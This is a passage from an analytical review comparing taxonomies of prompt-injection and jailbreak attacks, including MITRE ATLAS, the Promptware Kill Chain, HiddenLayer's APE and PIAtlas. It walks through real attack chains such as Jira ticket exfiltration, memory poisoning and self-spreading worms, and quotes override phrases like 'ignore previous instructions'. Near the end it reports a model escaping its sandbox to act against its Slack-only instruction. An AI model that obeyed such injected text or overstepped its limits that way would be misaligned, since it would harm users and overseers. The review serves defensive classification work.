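Overlap isn't always a fault. Damianakis and Psounis hold that attacks can combine several techniques in one text, and their taxonomy allows an attack to have several labels. However, their categories all describe how the attacker built the text. InjectLab's categories describe several different aspects of an attack, and Howard gives no rule for using more than one category. If a company files each incident in one column and counts ten prompt injections and four output manipulations, it can't tell whether the four also involved injection. A second company with identical incidents could report different totals.

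### No column for contextual poisoning

Howard writes that the matrix is "designed specifically for natural language manipulation, instruction override, and contextual poisoning". Contextual poisoning means planting text where it will influence the model later, for example in its memory or in documents it searches. None of the six columns is named after contextual poisoning or instruction override, though OwnYourAI.com widens Role Override to "Role/Instruction Override".

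A few techniques come close to contextual poisoning. Indirect Context Injection puts text in material the model reads, and Cross-Agent Prompt Poisoning appears to pass it from one agent to another. Neither name indicates whether the text remains after the conversation ends. Judging by its name and the consultancy's heading, Memory Spill extracts information from a memory rather than adding false information to it.

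Howard also excludes manipulation of vector stores, which are databases that hold passages as lists of numbers so that a program can find the ones closest in meaning to a question. Many applications use one to choose which documents go into the context. The exclusion makes sense when an intruder breaks into the database, since that is an ordinary network attack. But an outsider may be able to manipulate the store with words alone, by sending a company a document that its software adds automatically. Part of that attack takes place in a component that InjectLab leaves out, even though the attack works through language, which is InjectLab's subject.

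The matrix's coverage of plugins, the add-ons that let a model use other software, is also unclear. Howard names plugin abuse as a possible addition to future versions, but the consultancy already lists it as EH-T001. The paper and the list may describe different versions of the matrix.

### What the narrow scope gains

Because InjectLab covers only the prompt, one person can use it in an afternoon. A tester needs a computer with Python and access to a chatbot, but no access to the model's internals or training data. Howard designed the matrix partly for teaching, and its 19 techniques, each with an example, are a manageable introduction for students who have never seen a language attack.

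InjectLab also covers attacks that ATT&CK leaves out, with several entries for users who talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. It is more detailed, too. It separated direct from indirect injection 18 months before ATT&CK did, and it has further entries for disguised text, changed roles and messages between agents. Those entries give people planning tests ideas for what to try, even if they overlap, because testing the same weakness twice does little harm. Overlap is a bigger problem for an analyst who uses the entries to count incidents.

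OwnYourAI.com recommends the first of these uses, advising companies to try each technique on their own applications before attackers do. It also ranks the tactics by potential damage to a business, with Information Disclosure and Execution Hijack among the highest. It bases the ranking on its own experience and publishes no data. The Prompt Index recommends the matrix to testers, defenders and teachers. Neither reports having run such tests or used the matrix to classify an incident.

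## Arranging the matrix by stage of attack

InjectLab's columns mix goals, methods and kinds of system. A designer can avoid this by making every column represent the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, as ATT&CK does. MITRE's ATLAS matrix does this for attacks on AI systems, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) does it for attacks that begin with a prompt. However, these two schemes put prompt injection at different stages.

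### ATLAS and its growth

ATLAS covers AI systems of all kinds, from malware detectors to language models. When its website opened in June 2021, the matrix had 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) had imported from ATT&CK. Version 2026.07 of the data file also has 16. In matrix order, they are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact.

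MITRE (2026) links all of these to ATT&CK tactics except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access ranges from using a product with a model inside it to knowing the model's internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on. The columns are only loosely chronological, since these preparations come thirteenth, after data collection.

The matrix has grown quickly, largely because companies now connect models to tools and let them act as agents. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's release notes. By version 2026.07 it had 101 techniques and more than 70 sub-techniques. The September release added 15 entries, nearly all about agents. MITRE developed them with the security company Zenity, which already had its own matrix of attacks on agents. In October MITRE added the Lateral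 Movement tactic, which covers attackers who move from one part of an AI system to another. ATLAS now comes out monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter, so two companies that classify incidents by it need to check that they are using the same version.

### Maturity labels

Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a label for the evidence behind it:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
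- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a rehearsed attack or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

These labels, which InjectLab lacks, help a defender decide which entries to deal with first. But a technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. LLM Prompt Injection and its Direct form are Realized, while the Indirect form and a newer Triggered form are only Demonstrated. In the Triggered form, the text has no effect until a user's action or a system event activates it.

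Some labels also seem out of date. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is marked Feasible, yet its description cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The label for indirect injection may need revising too, since a known threat group has already used the technique in malware.

### Where prompt injection and jailbreaks sit

MITRE lists LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) only under Execution, although the technique's description mentions several other goals. In its case studies, MITRE usually records the steps towards those goals under other techniques.

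One case concerns Jira Service Management, helpdesk software from the company Atlassian, which lets support staff connect an AI model to their tickets. MITRE divides the researchers' attack into eight steps:

1. *Reconnaissance*: the researchers study how Atlassian connects models to the helpdesk.
2. *Reconnaissance*: they look for organisations with public helpdesk pages.
3. *Resource Development*: they write a prompt that asks for data from other tickets.
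4. *Initial Access*: they submit it as a support ticket.
5. *Execution*: a support engineer asks a model for help with the ticket, and the model acts on the prompt.
6. *Privilege Escalation*: the model uses tools that the researchers could not use themselves.
7. *Collection*: the model gathers details of other tickets.
8. *Exfiltration*: the model posts them in a reply that the researchers can read.

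Only the fifth step uses prompt injection. The fourth uses a separate technique for getting a prompt into a system through a public-facing application, and the last three involve techniques for using an agent's tools.

Each step in a case study has one tactic, but eight of the matrix's 101 techniques appear under more than one tactic. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) is under Defense Evasion because an attacker may want to get past the model's guidelines to obtain information or harmful text, and under Privilege Escalation because an attacker may want the model to use tools on their behalf. AI Agent Tool Invocation is under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

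The same technique can serve two goals in one attack. In another case, a researcher hid a prompt in a Google document and shared it with a ChatGPT user, so that the chatbot would save false facts in its memory. MITRE records the sharing as Initial Access. It records the same technique again as Persistence, because the document stays where it is and can affect other users and later chats.

Sorting by goal is harder when MITRE has separate entries for the same act. Extract LLM System Prompt is under Exfiltration because a system prompt can be valuable intellectual property. Discovery has a sub-technique for learning the system prompt in order to get around the model's safeguards. An analyst who sees a user extract a system prompt may not know which goal the user had. The two entries also have different maturity labels, Feasible under Exfiltration and Demonstrated under Discovery, although the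 conversation could be identical.

### Definitions inherited from network attacks

MITRE wrote several of the tactics with ordinary intrusions in mind, and the definitions don't always fit language attacks. Under Execution, for example, the adversary is "trying to run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software", and the definition keeps an example about a PowerShell script. In the Jira case, the researchers wrote a request in English and the model carried it out with Atlassian's own tools, so the researchers ran no code of their own. ATT&CK's new entries for prompt injection have the same problem.

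Defense Evasion has a similar problem. MITRE defines it as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. A jailbreak, however, gets past the safety training of the model under attack, which usually isn't a security product. The tactic also includes deceiving people by making a model's answers look trustworthy, for instance with false citations.

Version 2026.07 of ATLAS does not yet split this tactic as MITRE did in ATT&CK. If it did, disguised text would fit well under Stealth, and a jailbreak would probably belong under Defense Impairment, because it weakens a safeguard and often hides nothing.

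Privilege Escalation means gaining higher permissions, such as those of an administrator. A jailbroken model usually has the same permissions as before but uses them for the attacker. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no administrator accounts in the usual sense, and instead define privilege as the model's willingness to do things that it can do but that its training or system prompt forbids.

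### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" for text, image or audio prompts that work like malware, using an application's data and permissions for harmful ends. They argue that "prompt injection" has become too broad a label for these attacks and encourages developers to concentrate on the first step. They instead propose a chain of seven stages, which they apply to 36 studies and incidents. Their table of incidents gives the following totals for each stage.

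| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Attacks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Gets text into the model's context (prompt injection) | 36 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gets past a safety or capability limit (jailbreaking) | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps the text available for later use | 17 |
| Command and Control | Sends the system new instructions over time | 2 |
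| Lateral Movement | Spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Actions on Objective | Achieves the final aim, such as stealing data | 36 |

In promptware, reconnaissance comes after the break-in, rather than before it as in Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, and the prompt itself directs it. An attacker who plants text on a website may not know which application will read it, so the text can make the model look for useful files or tools. ATLAS calls this Discovery. An attacker who writes the prompt for a specific application can skip this stage, which may be why only one of the 36 attacks includes it.

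Command and Control is possible only after Persistence, and only if the application fetches text from the internet. The rest of the chain is more flexible. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip, merge or simultaneously carry out stages, and that the chain is "not a rigid taxonomy". Even jailbreaking is unnecessary if the attacker wants something the AI model would ordinarily do, such as forwarding an email.

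The two schemes also differ on when a prompt injection has happened. Brodt and colleagues consider Initial Access complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context. ATLAS places injection under Execution, which seems to require the model to act on the text. Suppose an email assistant reads a malicious message and ignores its instruction. The attacker has completed Initial Access in the kill chain, but in ATLAS has only delivered a prompt. A company that counts successful injections would therefore get a higher total using the kill chain.

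### How many stages attacks have covered

The 36 attacks date from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues count the stages in each one.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No attack covered six or seven stages. Twenty-two covered at least four, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15, which counts only attacks from the last period.

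In February 2023, researchers used a poisoned web page to make Microsoft's Bing Chat leak data, an early three-stage attack. The Morris II worm, demonstrated in March 2024, reached five stages. It arrived in an email, stayed in the mailbox and copied itself into messages that an AI assistant sent to other people. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it check a web page repeatedly for new commands. This was the first case of Command and Control through prompts alone. By August 2025, researchers had used calendar invitations to make Google's assistant operate smart-home devices and spy on users through Zoom.

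Attacks with more stages don't necessarily do more harm. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000. That attack had only three stages, while many of the longer ones were demonstrations.

The rise in the number of stages is also weaker evidence about attackers than it may appear. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, only three of them from 2023, and the targets changed over the same period. An attack can't persist in a chatbot that has no memory, or spread through an assistant that can't send messages. The figures therefore partly measure what applications had become able to do, which is still useful to a company deciding whether to give an assistant a memory or access to email.

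The totals depend on how one counts Persistence. Brodt and colleagues include text that stays in a mailbox or document store until the application retrieves it, as well as text saved in a memory that affects every later conversation. With the first kind, one email can both start the attack and count as Persistence. Nine of the 17 attacks with Persistence are of this kind. If this kind were not counted, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

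The table's Privilege Escalation column also covers more than jailbreaking. For GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the column lists automatic retrieval without a click from the user. This entry describes how the text reached the model, but it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have refused the request.

### Breaking the chain after the first step

The best reason to arrange a matrix by stage is that developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, so a defender needs to know what can still go wrong after an injection succeeds. The later columns of a stage-based matrix list those possibilities.

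Brodt and colleagues match 21 kinds of defence to the stages. Some of these don't have to recognise the original injection, as the following three examples show. To limit Persistence, an application can ask the user before saving anything to memory. To limit Lateral Movement, it can compare incoming and outgoing messages and flag text that is copying itself. For the final stage, a company can plant canary tokens, false secrets that set off an alarm when someone accesses or sends them.

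Some stages have few defences. Brodt and colleagues found three for Lateral Movement, three for Command and Control and none for Reconnaissance, though the lack of defences for Reconnaissance matters less while so few attacks use that stage. They also found that every defence that prevents a stage, rather than making it less likely, considerably restricts what the application can do.

Developers can also use the stages to assess an application's risk before an attack happens. An application that is open to injection but has no memory, no connection to other systems and no powerful tools is a smaller risk than one with all three.

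ATLAS supports the same approach by linking each defence to the techniques it limits. For example, MITRE lists segmenting an agent's components as a defence against attackers using its tools, collecting data, harvesting credentials and exfiltrating information, but not against prompt injection. In the Jira case, this defence would apply from the sixth step onwards.

Stages also let analysts compare incidents. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to diagram the sequence of steps in incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team used the results to identify "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Defending against one of these techniques could stop attacks that begin in different ways.

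### What the stages leave out

Arranging the matrix by stage gives an analyst little help in classifying attacks by their wording. MITRE describes nine common strategies for writing a jailbreak, including instruction override and roleplay, but lists them all in the text of one entry. Only disguised text has its own technique, LLM Prompt Obfuscation. The others have no identifiers, so an analyst who wants to count role overrides has to add a separate label.

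A familiar phrase isn't enough to identify an attack's stage. Brodt and colleagues give "ignore previous instructions" as an example of both early direct injection, under Initial Access, and early jailbreaking, under Privilege Escalation. Both placements are reasonable because the phrase can deliver an attacker's instruction and cancel a restriction at the same time.

One text can cover even more of the matrix. The prompt in the Jira ticket produced the last four of the eight steps. An analyst with full logs can separate them, since the tool calls and the reply leave their own records. Someone who has only the prompt, such as a researcher sorting a collection of published attacks, has to guess which steps would have followed. With an ordinary chatbot, the steps may not be separable at all, because a user who talks it into giving a forbidden answer can complete Initial Access, Privilege Escalation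 and Actions on Objective in a single message.

HiddenLayer's APE taxonomy avoids this by recording objectives and techniques separately. The difference matters most to people who build filters or test models, because they work with the text itself. For example, one malicious helpdesk ticket might give the model a direct order, while another assigns it a new identity. If both lead to the same theft, an analyst using ATLAS could record the same steps for each, even if a filter catches only one.

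## Arranging the matrix by features of the text

A matrix can separate those two helpdesk tickets if its columns stand for features visible in the text, such as a direct order or an assigned identity. The security company HiddenLayer built its Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy by grouping techniques its staff had seen in testing, research and real attacks. For PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis instead started from the decisions a model has to make before it acts on an instruction, and gave each decision its own class.

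Shortly before either scheme appeared, *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) sorted single-message attacks by the form and meaning of the prompt, without considering the harm it might do or how the attacker had produced it.

### Observed prompts and inferred objectives

*Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) describes an attack in four layers. A *prompt* is the exact text or series of inputs given to the model. A *technique* is a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as banning the words a model would use to refuse. A *tactic* is a group of techniques that exploit similar weaknesses. For example, the tactic Context Manipulation includes Tool Call Spoofing, which fakes the use of a tool, and Conversation Spoofing, which fakes an earlier exchange. The *objective* is what the attacker wants, and the taxonomy classifies it separately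 from the other three layers.

In APE, a tactic is a family of methods, while in ATT&CK it is a short-term goal. HiddenLayer made this change deliberately. In a network intrusion, a tactic such as Exfiltration describes both a phase of the attack and the intruder's goal. An attacker's goal is harder to identify from a prompt, because one technique can serve many goals. An attacker who gives a model a new character may want its system prompt, a forbidden answer or the use of a tool. The analyst can see the prompt and what the system did, but has to infer the attacker's intent. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* therefore advises analysts to tag the techniques first and add an objective only when the context supports one.

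This argument is strongest for a researcher who has prompts but no logs. Even then, the prompt often contains the immediate request, because the attacker has to tell the model what to do. The prompt is less likely to show why the attacker wants it done, or whether the prompt's author is a thief or a researcher.

Palo Alto Networks' *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* instead classifies attacks by their impact, because techniques keep changing and the company thinks impact matters more to most people who work with AI. Sorting by impact suits a manager deciding what to protect, but it is less useful to someone writing a filter, who needs to recognise an attack before it has any impact. In *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection*, written for Lasso Security, Saban separates text-based techniques from intent, much as APE does.

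### Rebuilding the list of objectives

The first version of APE had nine objectives in a flat list:

- alignment bypass or jailbreak
- task redirection or hijacking
- context leakage
- exploitation of tools or agents
- data leakage
- toxic output
- hallucination
- denial of service or resource exhaustion
- evasion of input or output filters

HiddenLayer later concluded that these entries mixed intentions with consequences, types of failure and ways past a control. Attackers evade a filter in order to do something else, and a jailbreak is often a step towards stealing data or misusing a tool. An analyst who saw a jailbroken assistant leak a customer's address could have filed the incident under at least two of the entries. InjectLab's columns have the same fault.

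In June 2026 HiddenLayer replaced the list with 22 objectives under three impacts, which come from a long-established way of dividing up computer security.

| Impact | What the attacker may want |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (exposing information) | The system prompt; internal policies or tool specifications; a user's data; data belonging to another user or customer; retrieved documents; secrets; training data; a copy of the model; protected content |
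| Integrity (changing how the system behaves) | A redirected task; a manipulated workflow; misinformation; steered recommendations; unauthorised tool use; unauthorised changes to the system's state; an exploit passed to another system; bias; content that breaks policy |
| Availability (making the system slow, costly or unusable) | Denial of service; slower responses; a larger bill, or "denial of wallet"; exhausted context windows, tokens or agent loops |

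Breaking content policy is the only objective with subtypes, such as help with phishing or self-harm. HiddenLayer added them because many companies watch these boundaries closely. The subtypes record the kind of content the attacker sought, and each application's policy determines whether producing it was a violation.

The new list is more consistent, but it still contains means as well as ends. Unauthorised tool use, for instance, comes under integrity, but in the attack on Atlassian's helpdesk software it exposed other people's tickets, which is a breach of confidentiality. Two analysts could still record that attack differently unless they agreed whether to list every objective or only the final one.

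HiddenLayer argues that the separate layer helps defenders choose protections, because a leaked password and an inflated bill require different ones even if both attacks begin with the same phrase.

### Keeping the techniques in order

The same revision, which HiddenLayer numbers version 3, also changed the list of techniques.

| Earlier technique | Change in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zero-Shot Prompting | Removed |
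| ASCII-Art; Overflow-Induced Amnesia; Attack Concatenation | Removed as separate techniques |
| Language Blindspotting | Became a subtype of Translated Language |
| Unspeakable Tokens | Moved under Glitch Tokens |
| Repeating Output | Moved under Stop-Token Prevention |
| Templating | Renamed Response Priming |

Zero-shot prompting means asking a model to do something without giving it examples. Most people do this when they use a chatbot, so the label didn't distinguish attacks from ordinary use. The problem with Language Blindspotting was that it was a narrower form of a technique already in the taxonomy. The new name, Response Priming, describes text that seeds the model's reply with wording the attacker prefers.

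HiddenLayer also added three techniques. Pretexting gives a made-up justification for a restricted request. In Refusal Hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model's refusal contain the content they want. Safety / Judge Model Manipulation targets a second model that checks the first one's work.

The rule that techniques must be visible is hard to apply to pretexting. An analyst can see that a user claims to be running a safety evaluation, but can't tell from the words whether the claim is false, because a real evaluator could write the same sentence. Parker and colleagues accept that harmless prompts may fall into their categories and that some malicious prompts use no special technique.

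HiddenLayer asks contributors of new entries to describe a distinct approach, not a minor change of wording, and to explain how it differs from existing entries. It prefers techniques from real systems, credible research or repeatable tests over purely hypothetical ones. This standard of evidence is looser than MITRE's for ATT&CK, which normally requires use by an attacker, but it still limits the matrix's growth. By comparison, CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* lists more than 220 named techniques, covering both the paths an injection can take and the ways of writing one.

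As with ATT&CK, updates to the matrix cause problems for users. HiddenLayer rewrote the description of every tactic and technique in the 2026 revision, so even a label whose name stayed the same may now cover slightly different prompts.

### Six decisions, six classes

Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send the notes of a meeting to an outside address. Damianakis and Psounis keep that request fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. To answer, they drew on how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and which attacks researchers have recorded. They describe the handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on one part of the text:

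1. The model reads the text.
2. It attributes the text to a source.
3. It recognises an instruction and ranks it against the instructions it already has.
4. It weighs the reasons for complying.
5. It judges the request within its situation.
6. It chooses the form of its response.

This is a simplified account of a model's behavior. Damianakis and Psounis don't suggest that the model internally carries out six corresponding steps. They assign each part of the text to a class, and they number the classes in a different order from the decisions.

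| Class | Part of the text that changes | Techniques | A defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | Training the model to rank instructions |
| F2 Structural Spoofing | Its apparent source | 5 | Marking untrusted text off from the rest |
| F3 Obfuscation | Its legibility | 8 | Decoding text before checking it |
| F4 Social Engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | Verifying authority outside the prompt |
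| F5 Scenario Framing | The situation, meaning the world or role | 4 | Limits on personas |
| F6 Output Coercion | The form of the response | 3 | Checking what the model produces |

In the email example, a plain order to send the notes uses only Instruction Manipulation. The attacker could also format the order like a system message (F2), encode it (F3), claim a manager's authority (F4), present it as part of a game (F5) or dictate how the reply must begin (F6). The notes and the address would be the same in every version.

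Each class exploits something developers want the model to do or something it learned from its training text. Structural Spoofing, for example, exploits models' learned trust in the format of a conversation. Social Engineering exploits their trained helpfulness and a susceptibility to social pressure that comes from human writing.

The six classes contain 34 techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis divide each class by a single criterion. They divide Structural Spoofing by the trusted element the text imitates, Social Engineering by the principle of persuasion, and Scenario Framing by the part of the situation the text replaces. This prevents the kind of overlap found in InjectLab's first column. The techniques have 131 sub-techniques, which are recognisable forms that public sources have documented. Damianakis and Psounis offer these as illustrations and expect the list to grow.

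Damianakis and Psounis apply a class to a *span*, the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, and an attack usually contains several spans. If one phrase gives the model a persona and another cancels its existing rules, the attack is labeled both F5 and F1. They compare this to the periodic table, in which each element has one place although a molecule combines several elements. ATT&CK's rule that each sub-technique has one parent causes less trouble here, because the analyst doesn't have to fit the whole attack into a single class.

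To decide whether a class applies, an analyst compares the text with a plain command making the same request and checks whether the part that class covers has changed. The analyst decodes any disguised text first, because the other tests require reading it, and considers Instruction Manipulation last. Even a plain command counts as F1, so every injection receives at least one label. HiddenLayer dropped Zero-Shot Prompting because it was too close to ordinary use, but Damianakis and Psounis can keep "plain command" as a technique because they classify only texts they already regard as injections.

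### Delivery, goal and search method

Damianakis and Psounis leave three aspects of an attack out of the taxonomy.

*Delivery* is how the text reaches the model. It includes whether the injection is direct or indirect, whether it arrives by email or web page, whether the model receives it as text, image or audio, and how the attacker spreads an attack over several messages. The *goal* is what the attacker requests, such as stolen data or harmful content. The *search method* is how the attacker found the wording, for example by hand or with a program that tries many variations. Damianakis and Psounis exclude the goal even when the prompt states it, because an attacker can change the request and keep the construction.

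These exclusions keep the taxonomy small as AI systems change. Damianakis and Psounis treat tool descriptions, memories and other agents as new channels for familiar constructions, so attacks through them need no new classes. For the same reason, PIAtlas has no class for contextual poisoning.

Some boundaries are less natural. An attacker can hide text from a human reviewer in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display on the page. The model still receives ordinary words, so this counts as Delivery. Invisible Unicode characters also hide text from people, but they change the characters the model receives, so they count as Obfuscation. An analyst studying attacks that evade human reviewers would have to look in both categories.

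APE includes much of what PIAtlas leaves out. APE lists Crescendo, in which an attacker escalates gradually over a conversation, as a technique, while Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately. APE also defines Algorithmic Attacks partly by how the attacker found the text, and its Multi-LLM Attacks require a system with more than one model. These entries fit HiddenLayer's standard of what an analyst can see in the whole interaction, but someone with only the prompt might miss them.

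The two schemes also group similar techniques differently. Damianakis and Psounis found that the techniques in APE's Cognitive Manipulation tactic fall under five of PIAtlas's six classes. A company would therefore have to convert its records from APE's tactics to PIAtlas's classes technique by technique.

### When a class can change

PIAtlas also has written rules for revising its classes. Damianakis and Psounis would add one only if a candidate met all four of these conditions:

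- It changes a model's decision in a way that no existing class covers.
- It can't become a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- Defenders can target it with a different kind of defence from those for existing classes.

A candidate that fails either of the first two tests becomes a technique or sub-technique. Damianakis and Psounis would merge two classes if models turned out to read both parts of the text in one decision, or if every technique in one class could move to the other and work the same way.

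Damianakis and Psounis have already applied these rules to several proposals. Some attackers fill the context with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and others forge a record of the model's own reasoning. Both techniques go under Structural Spoofing because they fake parts of a conversation. Meaningless strings found by an optimising program usually go under Obfuscation, whichever program found them.

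The conditions on sources and defences resemble MITRE's approach to ATT&CK. In PIAtlas, instruction override is a technique in F1 and role override falls mainly under F5. The two classes have different proposed defences, but listing them doesn't show that either defence stops its own class and misses the other.

The first ground for merging classes may be difficult to apply. Researchers can measure whether a model complies more often when they change part of the text, but it is much harder to tell whether the model made one decision or two.

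### How firm the number six is

Damianakis and Psounis call six a heuristic, "not a proven or final number", and give three reasons for using it.

Their broadest evidence is a comparison with the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 of these categories to at least one of their six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a channel, and none required a seventh class.

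This support is weaker than it appears from the totals. A plain command counts as Instruction Manipulation, so almost any attack that asks the model to do something will fit somewhere. A category that doesn't describe the text is counted as belonging to another axis, so it can't be evidence against the six classes either. Damianakis and Psounis also did the matching themselves, and some of the matches are loose. For "superior model", a jailbreak pattern from a 2023 study, they chose the closest techniques in two classes because the original definition was vague.

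They also argue that no class is redundant, since an attacker can change any one part while leaving the other five alone. For example, the same claim to authority can appear as a sentence (F4) or as a fake label that marks the text as a system message (F2). The classes therefore describe different things an attacker can write, though a model might still respond to two of them in the same way.

The remaining reason for the number of tactics is convenience. Finer divisions would serve the same purpose as techniques, and broader ones would combine things that attackers change separately. Damianakis and Psounis concede that other numbers are possible. In their view, Social Engineering and Scenario Framing could reasonably form one class, but its label would no longer show whether the attacker had argued for compliance or altered the setting of the request.

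Obfuscation fits the derivation least well. It is the only class that can share a span of text with another, because it rewrites the words that carry the other class. Damianakis and Psounis find guidance in OpenAI's *Model Spec* for five of the six decisions, all but legibility. Obfuscation also works partly by getting text past filters that inspect it before the model does, and a filter's failure isn't a decision by the model. The class is still worth keeping for practical purposes, because decoding a disguised message is a different task from judging the request it contains.

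Researchers can test PIAtlas's claim that there are six classes by changing a part of a text that none of the six covers. If the change makes the model more likely to comply, PIAtlas would need a seventh class.

### What the words alone cannot show

A label that describes how a text is constructed doesn't establish that the text is an attack, as the mathematics tutor example showed. Before using PIAtlas, an analyst needs to know whose instructions came first.

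Classifying an attack by its wording also reveals little when the clever part is the delivery. In August 2025 the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. The attack used a plain instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. PIAtlas labels this a plain command, as it would if the text were visible on the page. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar pattern in many of the incidents they examined, and acknowledge that their classes don't show "where most attack effort goes".

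An attack's construction also doesn't indicate whether it worked. The same forged system message may succeed against one model and fail against another. If a text contains an instruction to wait for a certain event before acting, PIAtlas can label that condition, but not how long the text stayed in the system or what effect it eventually had.

An analyst can record these facts in separate fields, as Damianakis and Psounis do in their collection of attacks. They note whether each text was direct or indirect and what kind of application it was meant for.

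Another solution is to add a second dimension to the matrix. *Talk Is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) crosses four targets, such as stealing information and disrupting a service, with six techniques defined by the layer of defence an attack gets past. The 24 cells summarise a taxonomy of 507 entries, 401 from published attacks and 106 from reasoning about possible threats. Only three of the six techniques correspond to classes in PIAtlas. The other three are indirect injection, attacks through images or sound, and attacks that require access to the model's internals.

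Iyer and colleagues used this matrix to check six public sets of test attacks and found no standard test for disrupting a service, even though published attacks of this kind had multiplied a model's token use 46-fold. An analyst using PIAtlas alone could miss this gap, because a set of tests can include all six classes of construction without containing an attack meant to exhaust the system.

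## Instruction override and role override

An instruction override is text that tells a model to drop or replace an instruction it already has, or to rank it below a new one, when the existing instruction should take priority. A role override changes the identity a model adopts, and so which rules it applies. Analysts easily confuse the two with each other and with several related categories, partly because "role" has three meanings in this field.

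### What counts as an instruction override

An override requires an existing instruction or task to replace. The stock phrase "ignore previous instructions" has nothing to cancel in a model with no system prompt and no task. Damianakis and Psounis set the same condition for injection as a whole.

The earlier instruction also has to come from someone with more authority over the matter than whoever wrote the new text. This excludes a developer who revises a system prompt and a user who drops their own request. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that authority can be narrower than a person's rank suggests. Someone allowed to set a task might not be allowed to suspend or revoke it later, or might need a second person's approval. An instruction doesn't take precedence just because it is more recent or because it changed the model's behavior.

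PIAtlas lists six forms of override. The attacker can cancel earlier instructions, declare a reset, claim that the new instruction supersedes the old ones, revoke a policy, claim an exception to a rule, or give directives that contradict each other. The table compares override with related techniques, using the example of an attacker who wants the email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address.

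| What the attacker writes | Category in PIAtlas | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request to send the notes | Plain command | Nothing; this is the default |
| The request, with a claim that earlier instructions no longer count | Override | The instruction's rank |
| The request in capitals, repeated or marked as important | Emphasis | Its prominence |
| The request as one step of the user's own task | Task embedding | Its place in the task |
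| The request under a label that imitates a system message | Structural Spoofing | Its apparent source |
| The request, with a claim in ordinary prose to be the administrator | Social Engineering | The reason to comply |

The first four are all techniques of Instruction Manipulation. The differences between them can depend on punctuation. A row of symbols on its own line imitates a boundary in the conversation and counts as Structural Spoofing, while the same symbols attached to the command count as emphasis. If the attacker writes on that separate line that the conversation is starting over, the words count as an override.

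McHugh's model instead puts override phrases and forged formatting in one component, the "context-break", because both are meant to make the AI model treat the trusted instructions as finished and what follows as new instructions. This grouping suits an analyst who wants to know the purpose of each part of an attack. It is less useful to someone choosing a defence, since PIAtlas pairs override phrases mainly with training the model on which instructions take priority, and forged formatting with marking off untrusted text.

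Some user messages conflict with the system prompt without an obvious override. In an example from Yeung, the system prompt forbids questions about a fictional bank, and the user tells the model to answer them. Yeung calls the result a typical prompt injection. The message looks like a plain command because the user never mentions the rule, but an analyst could also classify it under PIAtlas's entry for contradiction.

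A later instruction can also displace an earlier one without any wording that cancels it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models tasks with up to five incompatible instructions, such as different ways of capitalising the names in a file. They tested most of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for 26 configurations in total, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions came from the user, a tool or a saved note, Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69% to 89% of the replies that obeyed either. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the figure was 51% to 58%. None of the instructions referred to another, so a displaced instruction is poor evidence that an attacker wrote an override.

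Reynolds discusses a real case of this kind that OpenAI reported in 2026. A long-running model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. A public code repository contained an instruction to submit results there as a proposed change. After about an hour, the model found a flaw in its sandbox and submitted the change. Reynolds argues that the incident alone doesn't show which text guided the model's action, and that it shouldn't be reduced to a prompt injection. Instead, an analyst should record separately what the model did, whether anyone had authorised it, how long the competing text had been present and whether any tool had failed.

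### Using and mentioning an instruction

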